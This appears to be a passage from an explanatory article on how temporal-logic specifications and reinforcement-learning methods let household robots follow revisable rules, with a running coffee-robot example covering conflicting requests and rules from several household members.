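The robot might respond to the new rule by taking every coffee to the hall table, if that path scores highest in its estimates. The sleeper would get the peace they asked for, but their coffee would be cold. Because the new rule requires no further training, software could first show the sleeper simulated mornings under it, provided somebody has built a simulator of the flat.

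In Jackermeier and Abate's own tests, DeepLTL satisfied 16 complicated formulas in 86% to 100% of runs. It also handled longer tasks than those it was trained on, succeeding in 95% of runs with six stages of reaching and avoiding. In a test designed to expose careless planning, an agent could choose between two zones, one of which was hard to reach without crossing forbidden ground. DeepLTL succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 9% for GCRL-LTL, which ignores safety when choosing a route.

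Because its rewards are discounted, an agent trained this way to work in a flat would prefer quick solutions, even if they made it slightly less likely to satisfy the formula. Performance also fell as the researchers raised the number of propositions from 8 to 20, and a home could easily have more than 20. An agent that never learns to make a particular proposition true will fail at every task that needs it.

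The last problem is that the propositions in these tests were mostly places the agent could go to. "The person is awake" is not a place, but the method treats it as another label to reach. The design doesn't distinguish events the robot should wait for from events it should bring about, so this robot too could have a reason to wake the sleeper.

### Automata as goals

Yalcinkaya and colleagues give the agent the automaton itself instead of paths through it. A graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows between states, condenses the automaton into a list of numbers called an embedding. The policy receives the embedding and the robot's observations. After each step, software updates the automaton's state, removes the parts that no longer matter and computes a new embedding.

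The network first trains on random automata in a dummy environment, where it chooses the labels directly instead of moving a robot. It earns a reward of 1 if every automaton ends up accepting and −1 if one gets stuck. The automata start as sequences of things to reach and avoid, and random changes then make them more varied. This training is meant to teach the network to navigate automata in general.

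A user's task can consist of several automata, all of which have to accept. Ten rules with three states each need 30 states this way, while a single automaton for all ten could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049. This form is convenient to revise, because the user can add or remove a household rule by adding or removing one small automaton. However, *One Subgoal at a Time* found that the approach's success rate fell on harder formulas, from 90% to 82% in the letter grid and from 94% to 70% among the coloured zones. The approach also can't represent endless tasks.

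Yalcinkaya and colleagues argue that automata are easy to interpret because "if one can understand a flow chart, one can understand a DFA" (an ordinary finite automaton). They didn't test this with users. They also note that subtle changes to an automaton can result in very different tasks. That makes the comparison less reassuring, since a single missing arrow is enough to cause the second-sleep gap.

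*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to teams, which can include helpers that have no task of their own. When Guo and colleagues gave several robots one shared formula in *SpecRLBench*, even GenZ-LTL satisfied it in only 69% to 80% of runs. But that agent had trained alone, and its designers did not intend it for teams.

### Combining behaviours that people have demonstrated

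*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris et al., 2026) trains a robot on human demonstrations rather than by trial and error, which is slow and can be dangerous on a real robot. One network learns to generate short movements like those in the demonstrations. Another learns to predict, for each generated movement, which propositions will be true the next time any of them changes. Training uses no formulas.

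When a user supplies a formula, software builds an automaton from it and gives each state a value. An accepting state has a value of 1, and a state from which the formula can no longer come true has a value of 0. Any other state's value starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ for each step between that state and acceptance. The robot evaluates a batch of proposed movements, 32 in one experiment, and carries out the one with the highest expected value.

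Suppose the coffee robot is in the state "nothing yet", with γ = 0.9, and a movement towards the hall table has an 80% chance of leading to a delivery, a 15% chance that the person wakes first, and a 5% chance that the robot strays into the bedroom. This movement scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.935. Waiting for the person to wake scores 0.9, so the robot sets off for the table. It will prefer any movement that leads straight to a delivery over waiting, as long as the risk of breaking the rule is under 10%. This limit follows from the choice of γ, and the sleeper never agreed to it.

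In a simulated workspace with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door, the robot learned from six hours of people playing with the objects. It then carried out six compound instructions, including conditional and repeating ones, with an average success rate of 94%. A real arm learned from 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers and pouring from it. It succeeded in all five attempts to pour into two bowls in turn for three full rounds.

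Users may also want a rule about something that has no proposition. Zoellner and colleagues tried three such rules: avoid a region, hold the gripper at a certain angle, and keep the gripper open. On its own, the robot completed the task and kept the rule in 14% of runs on average. When software adjusted each movement to increase the margin by which the robot kept the rule, this rose to 93%. The approach needs a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a distance. It would therefore suit "stay a metre away from the cot", but "don't come in while I'm on the phone" would still need a new proposition.

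Two of the older methods in the comparison first generated a plan, a predicted sequence of situations. For single goals, such as turning off a light, every plan satisfied the formula, but the robots often failed to follow it. Someone who approved a robot's plan on a screen could therefore be approving one the robot can't carry out.

Zoellner and colleagues don't guarantee that their robot will satisfy a formula, because it looks only one change ahead. Their results are still encouraging for revising formulas, since the robot followed many different instructions after one round of training. In this and the other experiments on new formulas, the researchers wrote the formulas. The experiments therefore show that agents can follow a revised formula, but they didn't test whether end users could write one.

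### Requests that can't be met

Some requests contradict each other in every situation, and software can detect this from the formula alone. Other requests make sense but are impossible in a particular flat because a door is locked or the machine is broken. An agent without a complete model of its surroundings can't always tell in advance that a request is impossible.

GenZ-LTL deals with such cases by abandoning a subgoal after a time limit. The limit is the longest that any subgoal took once training had settled, plus a margin. If the longest took 200 steps and the margin is 50%, the agent tries for 300 steps and then switches to another way of satisfying the formula, such as using a second coffee machine. During each attempt it still tries to avoid what it should avoid, so a failed attempt needn't prevent the next one from succeeding.

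If nothing works, the agent reports failure. Guo and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the task impossible, because the agent plans one subgoal at a time and may have reached a dead end that an agent planning further ahead would have avoided.

Conflicts that arise only on some mornings are harder to spot. Suppose the household asks for coffee at the bedside every day and no entry while the person is asleep:

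F (b AND d) AND G (b IMPLIES w)

The trace {w}, {b, d, w} satisfies this formula, so the formula passes the check for contradictions. But if the person sleeps through the whole episode, nothing the robot does can satisfy it. A robot rewarded only for satisfying the entire formula then has no incentive to satisfy either half, and loses no reward by driving into the bedroom.

GenZ-LTL would keep out and report failure, because its designers put safety before progress. Their example is a car that obeys the speed limit even though this makes the trip longer. This priority is clearly right when the robot is bringing coffee, but if it were bringing an inhaler to somebody having an asthma attack, most people would want the opposite. The formula can't determine which half should take priority, because AND doesn't rank them.

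If the software reports only that the robot failed, the user can't tell whether a door was locked, two rules clashed or the robot planned badly. When rules clash, the software could find which ones are responsible by removing one rule at a time and checking whether the rest still clash. If they do, it leaves that rule out. Otherwise, it puts the rule back. The remaining rules, often just two, clash only when all of them are present, and the software can show them to the user in the user's original words.

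When a conflict arises only on some mornings, the software could describe such a morning and ask the user what to do: "If you are still asleep at eight, I can't bring coffee to your bedside without coming in while you sleep. Should I leave it in the hall?" The answer would establish which requirement takes priority, which the formula doesn't specify. This approach seems promising because people have found concrete scenarios easier to judge than formulas, but it still needs testing on conflicts.

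### Whose rule prevails

More than one person may give the robot rules. Suppose the sleeper's partner wants coffee at the bedside at half past six, but the sleeper wants no visits before waking. If software joins everybody's rules with AND, each person has a veto, because adding a rule can only restrict the robot further. If the rules become rewards and penalties, the robot tends to follow the rule with the largest reward or penalty. A shield overrides any reward, but the rewards from a restraining bolt may not outweigh the robot's own rewards.

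The choice between these designs therefore largely determines who gets their way, and an engineer probably made that choice before the robot arrived. A household might prefer to give the sleeper the final say about the bedroom and the parents about the kitchen. Temporal logic has no operator for assigning this authority. The software would have to store who made each rule and whose rules take priority in which matters, and somebody would have to be in charge of those records.

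The question is more pressing for agents that accept new formulas immediately. When a change takes a night of training, other users have a chance to notice and object. Without that delay, the robot follows whoever spoke last, who could be a visitor or a young child.
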